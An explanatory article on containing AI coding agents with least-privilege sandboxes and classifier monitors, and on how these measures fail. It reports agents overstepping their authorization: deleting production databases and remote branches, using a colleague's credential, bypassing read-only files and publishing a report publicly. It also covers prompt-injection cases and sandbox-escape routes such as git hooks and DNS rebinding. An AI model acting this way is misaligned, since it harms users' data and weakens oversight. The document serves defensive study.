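# Least-privilege sandboxing and behavioral monitoring for containing coding agents

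## What a coding agent can do and why it needs containing

A coding agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and reach the network. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. While a chatbot returns text and leaves its user to decide what to do with it, a coding agent acts directly on the user's machine, sometimes for hours while the user does something else, so its errors can delete files or publish secrets. Containment means preventing serious harm from such errors and from outsiders hijacking the agent. The two main approaches are sandboxing, which puts dangerous things out of the agent's reach, and behavioral monitoring, in which another model judges what the agent does.

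### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer starts an agent from a terminal in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works*, the agent would likely run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's file and network access, the current folder, and finally the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, which is a request to carry out one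 action, such as running the test command. The harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Because every action starts as a request to the harness, the harness can refuse it, show it to the user or pass it to another program to judge. The outputs of these actions, such as error messages, comments in source files and fetched web pages, go into the same prompt as the developer's instructions, so anyone who can write any of that text can try to give the agent orders.

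Tool calls also vary widely in scope. One call might edit a single file, while another runs a shell command that can be a whole program and start other programs. One set of restrictions may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

### What the agent can reach

An agent started in a developer's terminal normally runs under the developer's account, so the operating system lets it do whatever the developer can do unless something restricts it further. Anthropic tells users that Claude can do anything they could do from the command line.

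The agent needs only the project folder and the test command to fix the failing test, but the developer's account gives it access to much more. The agent can usually read the rest of the home directory, including the keys and access tokens that developers keep in configuration files. It can download packages from public registries, which often means running strangers' code, and it may be able to publish packages under the developer's name. If the developer can deploy the product or log in to its database, the agent probably can too.

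Damage to production systems is also the hardest to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind a bad edit, but these checkpoints do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. An agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one running in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup on the same storage volume.

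### Why an agent might act dangerously

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons for containing coding agents: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, but the user may have meant only the local ones.

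Qu and colleagues treat overeager actions as a problem of authorization, separate from competence. They call an action overeager if the prompt doesn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. In their simplest scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. An overeager agent deletes the trash, but also an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. A benchmark that checked only whether the trash was gone would count this as a success. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt stated what the agent had consent to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement, which real users rarely include.

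Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish overeagerness from scheming, where a model works toward goals that diverge from the user's. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model simulate the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the agent's own credential stopped working while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, though the true propensity may be higher because in some runs the agent never found it. In another scenario, the file the agent had to edit was read-only, and the models got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. A read-only error can look like a fault to fix, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against changing such files. Two models then obeyed the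 rule in every session, but the third, Moonshot's Kimi K3, still broke it in 13, so a written instruction cannot replace a restriction that the agent is unable to lift.

An honest mistake comes from getting the facts wrong, for instance by taking a shared resource for a disposable test copy. In another incident from Anthropic's log that seems to fit, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. This could also be called overeager, because the boundary between overeagerness and honest mistakes is not sharp.

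Prompt injection is text planted in a file, web page or tool output that diverts the agent from the user's task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. For example, a hypothetical agent might fix a test as asked but also turn off the logging of its actions because it prefers to work unobserved. In its March post, Anthropic said it was not currently seeing this in practice. In June 2026, it reported that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Because the actions served the user's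 goals, they were not misalignment as Anthropic defined it, but the model's apparent awareness makes it hard to call them innocent overeagerness.

OpenAI also prepares for the possibility that the model will take unauthorized actions without a malicious user. Newer models seem to behave better in some of these respects. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace tests.

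### Asking, preventing and judging

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, its fallback was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

The harness could have given the user an approval prompt, which shows one action and waits for a yes or no. This protects users who read the prompt, but users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many approve them by reflex.

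A sandbox could have blocked the upload. A sandbox is an environment that sets hard limits on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system, network or credential system enforces these limits regardless of the model's output. If the code-sharing site isn't on the sandbox's allowlist, its list of permitted destinations, the upload fails, even when the user wants to publish the report.

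A monitor, which is a model that judges an agent's actions or reasoning, stopped the upload. In auto mode, Claude Code sends tool calls that its standing rules don't settle to a classifier, which blocked this one and prompted the user for what to do next. Unlike a network rule, a monitor can take into account what the user requested, but it can also misjudge the request.

### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

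The standard principle for deciding what to put inside a sandbox is least privilege. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose of the principle is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

Organizations have never followed the principle of least privilege closely. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says companies settled for permissions by role because resetting an employee's access for every task was impractical. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. An agent that inherits such an account also gets the unused permissions.

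Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares them with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the declaration against the code. An agent starts with only a request in ordinary language and in effect writes the program as it goes. The paper's example is the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a service for hosting code and tracking work on it). The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else, but nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived.

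If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change again. Clearing the agent's context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, the new permissions have to be chosen with untrusted text present, and an attacker may have written some of that text to widen the permissions.

Parkinson and colleagues show the same difficulty with credentials. With a broad but common type of access token for GitHub, another code-hosting service, a coding assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two tools, both read-only, so a narrower token would be enough. But the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

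Choosing an agent's tools is only part of limiting its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which someone has to set limits: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs one, which file or recipient the call names, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Permission to use the shell leaves most of these limits unset. *SkillScope* (2026), which examines packaged instructions and code for agents, adds that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. If a user asks only for a local summary of risky code changes, the package should do no more than have the agent read the changes and write a report.

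*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. Because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, software can compute the permissions when someone assigns it, which was never feasible for employees. That seems right for the GitLab comment but is less convincing for the failing test, where nobody knows at first whether the problem is in the code, an outdated package or a service the test contacts. Parkinson and colleagues would let the agent start with few permissions and temporarily get more, within bounds the owner sets and at a cost the agent can see when it plans. They present this as a research proposal and leave open how well it would work.

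### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor avoids much of this difficulty because it can assess each action as it comes up, but it will make some errors. Its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 10 of them dangerous. The monitor blocks 8 of the 10 and misses 2, a false negative rate of 20%. It also blocks 20 of the 990 harmless calls, a false positive rate of about 2%. Even at that low rate, 20 of the 28 blocked calls are harmless, because harmless calls are so much more common. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, and a monitor that blocked every call would have a false negative rate of zero but make the agent unusable.

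The more dangerous attempts an agent makes, the more likely one is to get past the monitor. If it makes five attempts and each has an independent 20% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be lower or higher. It could be lower because a monitor that recognizes one version of an action may well recognize the next, or higher because an attacker who finds a gap can use it again.

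### Which defense comes first

People who put hard limits first do not want security to depend on such odds. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic gatekeeper might refuse unauthorized access 99% of the time and still let an attacker in 1% of the time, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. A hard limit such as withholding a credential keeps the agent from misusing it, however capable the agent becomes.

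The case for putting monitors first is based on two problems with sandboxes: they take work to maintain, and they can't distinguish wanted from unwanted uses of the same permission. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An agent with permission to delete branches, for example, can also delete the ones its user wanted to keep. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, though it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

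Others favor layering both approaches. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt probabilistic defenses but still favor combining hardened models with enforced limits and user-level safeguards such as approvals, because hardening any single component is rarely enough. After its July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen both isolation and monitoring. The publication Transformer reported that OpenAI also warns that the monitor it built for GPT-6 Astra may miss misaligned behavior, and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

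## The case for hard limits on files, network, packages and secrets

A planted instruction or a mistaken belief that a production database is a test copy can change what a model outputs, but not which files the operating system will open for the agent's commands. People who favor hard limits therefore want checks to happen outside the model, where nothing it has read or concluded can affect the result. Madatha (2026) argues more generally in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* that controls on an agent should be ordinary, testable code, because one unpredictable component can't be trusted to keep another in check.

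They also value being able to inspect a limit before relying on it. Users can read a sandbox's policy before the agent starts and test it without any model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a command that runs any program under the Codex sandbox, so users can see what it blocks. They can also measure a monitor's past accuracy, but nobody can predict from its weights how it will handle the next command.

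Hard limits also don't require guessing the agent's intent, since they block an action whether the agent is hijacked, confused or too eager to help.

Madatha's rule needs a qualification, because controls written in ordinary code can also be weak. Madatha's own system partly relies on matching commands against a list of known attack patterns. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that matching a program's name cannot stop hostile code, which can rename the tool or reimplement it. Stronger limits restrict effects, such as opening a file or a connection, regardless of how the command is worded.

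Few projects write such limits down. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public repositories and found that under 1% declared any permission boundaries, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflow files. Madatha calls the under-1% figure only indicative, because the program that searched for declarations was fragile and found just 31 true cases. A project that declares no boundaries may also still be sandboxed by its harness's defaults.

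### Files

The simplest file limit lists the folders a program may read and the folders it may write to. On a developer's own machine, Codex can by default write only in the workspace, which OpenAI defines as the current folder plus temporary folders. It needs approval to edit anything else. OpenAI recommends read-only access for folders not under version control, presumably because nobody could roll back a bad edit there.

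A write limit prevents deletion and tampering but does not protect confidentiality, since a program can copy a key it has no permission to change. Wang and Zheng therefore argue that a sandbox on a developer's machine must deny access to the rest of the home directory by default. Read limits are harder to get right because compilers and test runners read libraries and settings from all over the machine, and a strict allowlist can break them. When a user restricts reading on macOS, Codex adds a curated set of system rules to keep common tools working.

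Some files inside the workspace also need protection, because other programs treat them as instructions. Git, the version-control system, can run scripts called hooks when someone commits, and it normally keeps them in the project's .git folder. If a sandboxed agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit would run it outside the sandbox, with all the developer's access. Codex therefore keeps .git and two agent configuration folders read-only, including everything inside them.

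Anthropic offers a similar protection in its sandbox runtime, a beta tool that can wrap all of Claude Code. The runtime blocks writes to git hooks, shell startup files and several Claude Code settings files. Anthropic warns that a user's write permissions can still include other paths from which Claude Code loads its configuration. A session that can change those could plant rules or programs that run without a sandbox at the next launch, so users should deny these paths explicitly. On macOS the runtime checks each write as it happens. The protection is weaker on Linux, where the runtime lists the protected files at launch and misses any repository that the agent downloads later.

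When the agent asks to run the test suite, the harness starts the command inside the sandbox. On macOS, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox. The harness supplies a profile of rules, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each attempt to open a file against them. On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, which gives the command its own view of the file system, where some folders are read-only and others don't appear. Codex also uses seccomp to filter system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, and it can refuse calls that a program might use to get around its restrictions.

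Any program that the command starts inherits the same restrictions and cannot lift them. This makes the approach suitable for a shell, where a test command may start an interpreter that loads dozens of packages and starts a compiler. Nobody has to predict that sequence or approve each step.

The inheritance only helps for actions that start inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file-editing tools run directly on the host machine, as do its hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) and the outside servers that provide extra tools. Bolin noted a similar gap in Codex. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs, and advises putting the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

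### Network

By default, Codex blocks network access for commands it runs on a developer's machine. The model still works because the harness contacts the model provider from outside the command's sandbox. An offline sandbox therefore doesn't keep code private from the provider. Anthropic notes that, in its own product, prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without isolation. Codex can also search the web while its commands stay offline. By default, it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces its exposure to instructions planted on live pages.

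Many tasks need some network access, so all outgoing traffic usually must pass through a proxy, a program that blocks any destination not on an allowlist. In Codex, an empty allowlist blocks all outside destinations, and a rule that denies a site always overrides one that allows it. But Codex's proxy is a separate setting that is off by default, and a user who turns on network access without it gives the agent's commands unrestricted access to the internet.

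The proxy also has to check which IP address a domain name points to, because the domain's owner can change the address after the proxy has approved the name. This trick, called DNS rebinding, can turn an allowed name into a route to machines on the developer's private network. Codex blocks names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI describes the check as best-effort and says that full prevention would require keeping the address fixed for the whole connection. Wang and Zheng's sandbox keeps addresses fixed by looking up every allowed name once at the start, but this means users can't allow all the subdomains of a site with a single rule.

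A harder problem is that one destination can serve many customers. New environments for Claude Code's cloud sessions start with an allowlist that Anthropic publishes. The list includes package registries and code-hosting sites, but also every subdomain of Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where anyone can rent storage. An agent that is allowed to reach a service for its work may also be able to reach an attacker's account on it.

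Narrower rules can depend on the request as well as the destination. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a proxy that lets an agent read from GitHub's API but blocks requests that write to it. Wang and Zheng's proxy supports rules on the type of request and the path within a site. For encrypted traffic, which is most of the web, it can apply these rules only if the sandboxed program trusts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Even a read request can leak data in its URL, so read-only rules protect best at hosts whose logs the attacker can't see.

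File limits and network limits depend on each other. According to InfoQ's (2025) report on Anthropic's design, without network isolation a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The git hook is an example of this second route, because code written to the right file runs later in a process that has no network restrictions.

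### Packages

Code in a third-party package can run at two points. Many package managers let a package include a script that runs during installation, with the permissions of whoever started the installation. The package's main code runs when the project loads it, for instance during a test. Installing one package can also install many others that the developer has never heard of. An agent that installs packages on its own adds to the risk, since it may choose one because of a planted instruction or get the name wrong.

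Installing dependencies requires network access, which a cautious policy would withhold. Codex's cloud version therefore splits each task into two phases. A setup script with full internet access first installs the dependencies the project specifies. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment, so by default the model has no connection when it reads untrusted files. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the risks behind this default, including prompt injection, leaks of code or secrets, and malware.

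The split works well when someone knows the dependencies in advance. It works less well for the failing test if the cause is an outdated package, because an offline agent can diagnose the problem but can't download the new version. The user then has to change the setup or allow network access.

Claude Code's cloud sessions make the opposite choice. They also run a setup script before the agent starts, but by default the agent can still reach package registries afterwards and install what it needs. This saves a restart but leaves a permanent opening to sites that distribute strangers' code, and a package service has already been the way out of one sandbox.

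If setup takes less than about five minutes, Claude Code also saves a snapshot of the file system afterward and starts later sessions from it for roughly a week. This saves time, but a bad package installed during setup would stay in place until the next rebuild.

### Secrets

The surest way to stop an agent from leaking a credential is not to give it one. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. The script can therefore use a password to download a company's private packages without exposing the password to the agent.

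Storing a key in an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up, gives no such protection. OpenAI says that code generated by an agent can read these values, and Anthropic warns that anyone who uses a shared cloud environment can read them too. The mistake is easy to make because environment variables are a common way to pass keys to ordinary software.

Some tasks do need a credential while the agent is working. The agent may have to push its finished code to GitHub, for example. Claude Code's cloud sessions handle this with a proxy that holds the credential on the agent's behalf. It works like this:

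1. The user's real GitHub token stays on Anthropic's servers and never enters the session's virtual machine.
2. Inside the machine, git uses a substitute credential with a narrow scope.
3. When git contacts GitHub, the request goes to the proxy, which verifies the substitute and checks whether it permits the operation.
4. If so, the proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request.

Code that steals the substitute gets something much less useful than the token. During the session, the proxy also blocks the agent from deleting branches and from making API requests about repositories that the user hasn't attached to the session.

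InfoQ reported in 2025 that the proxy could restrict the agent's pushes to the configured branch. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and users who want that limit have to set it on GitHub. An organization that relied on the earlier description could leave its main branch open to pushes from the agent.

Anthropic applies the same idea to keys for other services. A user stores a key with a list of the hosts that may receive it, and a proxy attaches the key to matching requests after they leave the virtual machine. OpenAI similarly recommends that developers who build on its agent service use a broker that adds secrets only to approved requests.

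Keeping a key away from the agent prevents theft but not misuse. A hijacked agent can still send any request that the proxy will approve, and the service will treat that request as the user's. Storing a key in Claude Code's cloud environment also widens network access slightly, because sessions can then reach the key's hosts even if the allowlist leaves them out. The possible harm therefore depends on the key's permissions, and a proxy that makes a read-only key quite safe doesn't make an administrator's key safe.

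### A poisoned dependency

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test updates an outdated package, and an attacker has added malicious code to the new version. When the test suite loads the package, the attacker's code looks for the developer's SSH key and tries to send it to a server. Without a sandbox, both steps succeed because the code runs under the developer's account.

In a sandbox on the developer's laptop, the package's code runs as a descendant of the agent's test command and inherits its restrictions. If the policy hides the home directory, the code can't read the key and has nothing to send. If the policy only restricts writing, the code can read the key, and only the network limits can keep it from being sent to the attacker. The connection fails if the network is off. It also fails under an allowlist, unless the attacker uses an allowed server or an account on an allowed shared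 service. Because the file and network limits are independent, a mistake in one need not give the attacker the key.

The attacker's code could also try to plant a script that runs later, when the developer works outside the sandbox. The protected folders block the obvious places to put one, but they can't include the project's source files, because the agent has to edit those. If the attacker's code alters a source file and the developer later runs the program outside the sandbox, the altered code runs with the developer's full access. File limits can't prevent this, so a person or a tool has to review the changes before they leave the sandbox.

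Each Claude Code cloud session runs in a fresh virtual machine that contains a copy of the repository but not the SSH key. The GitHub token stays behind the proxy. The attacker's code would find only the repository, the substitute credential and any secrets the user had put in environment variables.

The result is worse if the attacker's code runs at installation during Codex's cloud setup, when the internet is fully open and the secrets are still present, so neither limit applies. The two-phase design protects the secrets from the agent but not from the packages. Users can reduce this risk by keeping secrets out of setup where possible and installing only specific versions that someone has already checked. Claude Code's setup script has less access to secrets, because it runs before the environment's variables are set and the proxy never attaches stored keys to its requests.

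### What the sandbox shares with the host

All these limits work only if the agent cannot escape the sandbox, and how much the user has to trust depends on what the sandbox shares with the host machine. A process sandbox such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap runs the command on the developer's own system and restricts what it can access. A container has its own system files and programs but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The table gives approximate startup times from Wang and Zheng.

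| Approach | What it shares with the host | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | The kernel, and the host's own files and tools except those the policy hides | 30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel, and any folders the user connects to it | 300 ms |
| Container with an extra kernel layer (gVisor) | The host's kernel, but mostly behind a second kernel that handles the program's requests | 200 ms |
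| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The physical hardware, and any folders the user connects to it | 100 ms |

A flaw in a shared kernel could let a program escape a process sandbox or a container, however careful the policy. Wang and Zheng's sandbox is not meant to withstand kernel flaws, and they say a small virtual machine remains the right choice when mutually hostile users share a computer. Anthropic also describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation.

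Even a strong container doesn't protect the data inside it from code that runs there. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's own credentials. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. For this reason, OpenAI's example container adds a firewall with an allowlist and keeps bubblewrap available to isolate individual commands within the container.

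Process sandboxes remain popular on laptops because agents run so many short commands. A startup delay of a third of a second is trivial for a server that runs all day, but it adds up for an agent that may run tests and scripts dozens of times a minute. A process sandbox can also use the compilers and packages the developer has already installed, while a container or virtual machine needs its own. Startup time hardly matters for long unattended tasks, so the case for a virtual machine is stronger there.

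### Narrower and shorter permissions

The limits so far are coarse. They apply to a whole session and treat every file in the workspace alike, although fixing one test might take only three files. Researchers have been trying to match permissions more closely to what each task needs. Whoever writes such a policy has to judge what the task needs, which partly brings back the guessing about intent that hard limits were supposed to avoid.

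One approach is to test which permissions a task can do without. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that coding agents read to learn a project's conventions. An attacker can plant demands in these files, such as uploading an archive before finishing. Aletheia has a model translate the file into a list of permissions. It then runs the task once with all of them and once more for each permission, with that one removed but the instructions unchanged. If the code passes the same tests both times, and the removal actually reduced access, the task didn't need the permission and Aletheia flags the file.

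Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, it averaged 44 seconds and 22 cents per file. Every run used the same model and the same task, renaming a function. That task needs almost no access, so a request to contact a server stands out. An attack that misused a connection the task required would be much harder to catch, because the task would fail without that connection. The method also tests permissions one at a time, but a task that succeeds when either of two permissions is removed may fail when both are.

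An agent can need a permission for ten minutes and then keep it for hours. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a system called PORTICO to revoke such permissions. A contract for each task lists the agent's initial permissions, the additional ones it may request and the events that end them. In the main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and requests access to the second when it needs it. PORTICO issues a temporary handle and cancels it once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent can't keep or regain access by making claims about its progress.

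Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed all 10 runs. When the agent then tried to use an expired permission, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other version allowed all 10. This mainly confirms that the mechanism works as designed. So does its record of zero forbidden actions in the main experiments, because the contract PORTICO enforced also defined which actions were forbidden.

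Agents completed fewer tasks under PORTICO than under looser controls. On a set of ordinary coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. When agents couldn't request anything beyond their initial permissions, the success rate fell to 21%, which shows how badly a narrow static policy can fit real work. In another comparison, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model profile with PORTICO, and all 42 with a version that never revoked access. Some contracts had withdrawn access too early, and some agents never asked for it again. The main test on real software projects showed no safety gain, because even the agents with full access stayed within bounds in all 14 tasks. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write.

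Writing a contract for every request would be impractical for most users, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model do it. Progent's policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, for example that the agent may send chat messages but only to one person. It blocks any call that matches no rule. The model writes the first version from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could manipulate the model into proposing a looser policy, so Progent checks each change with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Changes that permit no new calls take effect at once, and any others need approval from a person or a fixed setting.

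Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. Since Progent checks every call, the attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls that the policy allowed.

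These results may not carry over fully to coding agents. A rule can easily restrict who receives a chat message, because the recipient is a separate field. A shell command is text that may start any number of programs, and a rule about its wording has the problem Wang and Zheng raised about renamed tools. PORTICO refuses commands it can't classify, or requires explicit approval for them, which is safe but would interrupt a good deal of ordinary development.

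Wang and Zheng's Sandlock works at the level of the operating system, where the wording doesn't matter. The Linux kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may write to, and a small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what happens at runtime. For instance, the supervisor can cut off the network for the rest of the run when an installation finishes and the tests begin. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until someone accepts or discards them.

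Sandlock passed all ten of the checks that Wang and Zheng drew from their threat model. It refused reads, writes and connections outside the policy, allowed those inside it, and enforced its caps on memory and processes. The checks show the rules work in ordinary use, but they did not include a determined attacker trying to break out. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to each command's startup, and common tools such as Python and Node ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wide range of development tools.

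Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read untrusted web pages without network access, then pass its output to another that has network access but can't open private files. A hijacked stage then lacks at least one of the permissions it needs to steal data. It can still pass misleading text to the next stage, and Sandlock can't check whether the author divided the task sensibly.

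## The case for a monitor that judges each action

An operating system can stop a program from deleting anything in a folder, but it can't determine which of those files the user wanted deleted. People who prioritize monitors argue that the danger of an action often depends on what the user asked for, so a rule that ignores the request will either block wanted work or allow damage.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The agent proposes deleting some files that belong to someone else. The agent is doing its job if the user was clearing up for the whole team, but a colleague loses data if the user meant only their own files. The command and the permissions it needs would be the same in both cases.

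Git pushes, which upload code to a server, pose the same problem. Anthropic notes that a push can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the code goes to the team's private repository or a public one. Both repositories may be on GitHub, so a list of permitted sites would allow both or block both.

Anthropic also describes two actions that its monitor blocked inside the company. One agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Another tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs during training jobs. Tighter credentials could have prevented both, but an agent that sets up access needs a credential that can grant it, and someone would have had to work out beforehand which grants to forbid.

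A monitor also needs less upkeep than a strict sandbox. The sandbox needs a new setting for each new tool or service, but a monitor can apply its general instructions about what is dangerous to tools and services that nobody has configured.

The main example is Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it launched as a preview on March 24, 2026 and became available to all users on July 10. Anthropic presented it as a middle path between approving every command by hand and skipping permission checks. Anthropic still recommended isolated environments, because auto mode's classifier could let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it lacked context about the environment.

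### Which calls reach the classifier

Suppose the developer who wanted the failing tests fixed also tells the agent to clean up the pull request, the set of changes proposed for colleagues to review. The agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests until they pass. It then combines its commits into one and tries to force-push the result, which would replace the branch's history on the server. If a colleague has added work to the branch in the meantime, the force-push may erase it.

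Most of the calls before the push can skip the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed order of checks. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can block a call, allow it or require approval. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier. Anthropic exempted edits inside the project because developers can review them through version control, and checking each one would slow down routine coding.

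Some exceptions keep dangerous calls from taking these shortcuts. Many users have broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, that in effect let the agent run anything. Auto mode suspends these rules because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier. Writes to git's internal folder, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings also go to the classifier, even when an allow rule covers them. Codex instead makes some of these files read-only.

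Commands that Claude Code recognizes as deleting the home directory or another critical folder bypass the classifier by default. In a terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers.

Some actions still bypass the classifier. Narrow allow rules, such as one for the project's test command, stay in force in auto mode, and Anthropic warns that they can let a destructive argument through unchecked. Users can choose to send nearly every shell command to the classifier, but this adds delay. Reads with the agent's file tools also skip the classifier, although an interactive user gets a prompt the first time the agent reads outside the working folder. To protect secrets, auto mode therefore relies mainly on stopping the agent from sending them out.

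### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

None of the shortcuts covers the force-push, so it goes to the classifier, which by default is Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier's fast stage produces a single token that means block or allow. It does no reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is allow, the command runs.

If the fast stage outputs "block", the reasoning stage gets the same input with a different final instruction, to think carefully before deciding. Because only the ending differs, the reasoning stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the fast stage.

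The reasoning stage reviews only the calls that the fast stage flags, which makes the whole system more permissive than the fast stage alone. In Anthropic's March tests, the reasoning stage cut the false positive rate on ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it let through some dangerous actions that the fast stage had flagged.

Claude Code blocks an action if it can't read the classifier's response. In newer versions, Anthropic's server can review actions as part of the agent's normal requests to the model, and Claude Code still blocks any action that comes back without a verdict.

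### Rules, exceptions and consent

Under the fixed part of its prompt, the classifier must judge an action by its real effect. A chain of commands counts as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess what the script does. Filters that match command names can't do this.

In March, the classifier had more than twenty default block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for example, by turning off logs), trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic now lists more than 40 kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default, including merging a pull request that no human has approved and starting another agent with its approvals turned off.

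One rule on the list forbids disabling a test that guards a security feature, which an agent might do to get past a failing test. But the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, so the rule presumably takes effect only when the agent makes the change through the shell or tries to commit it.

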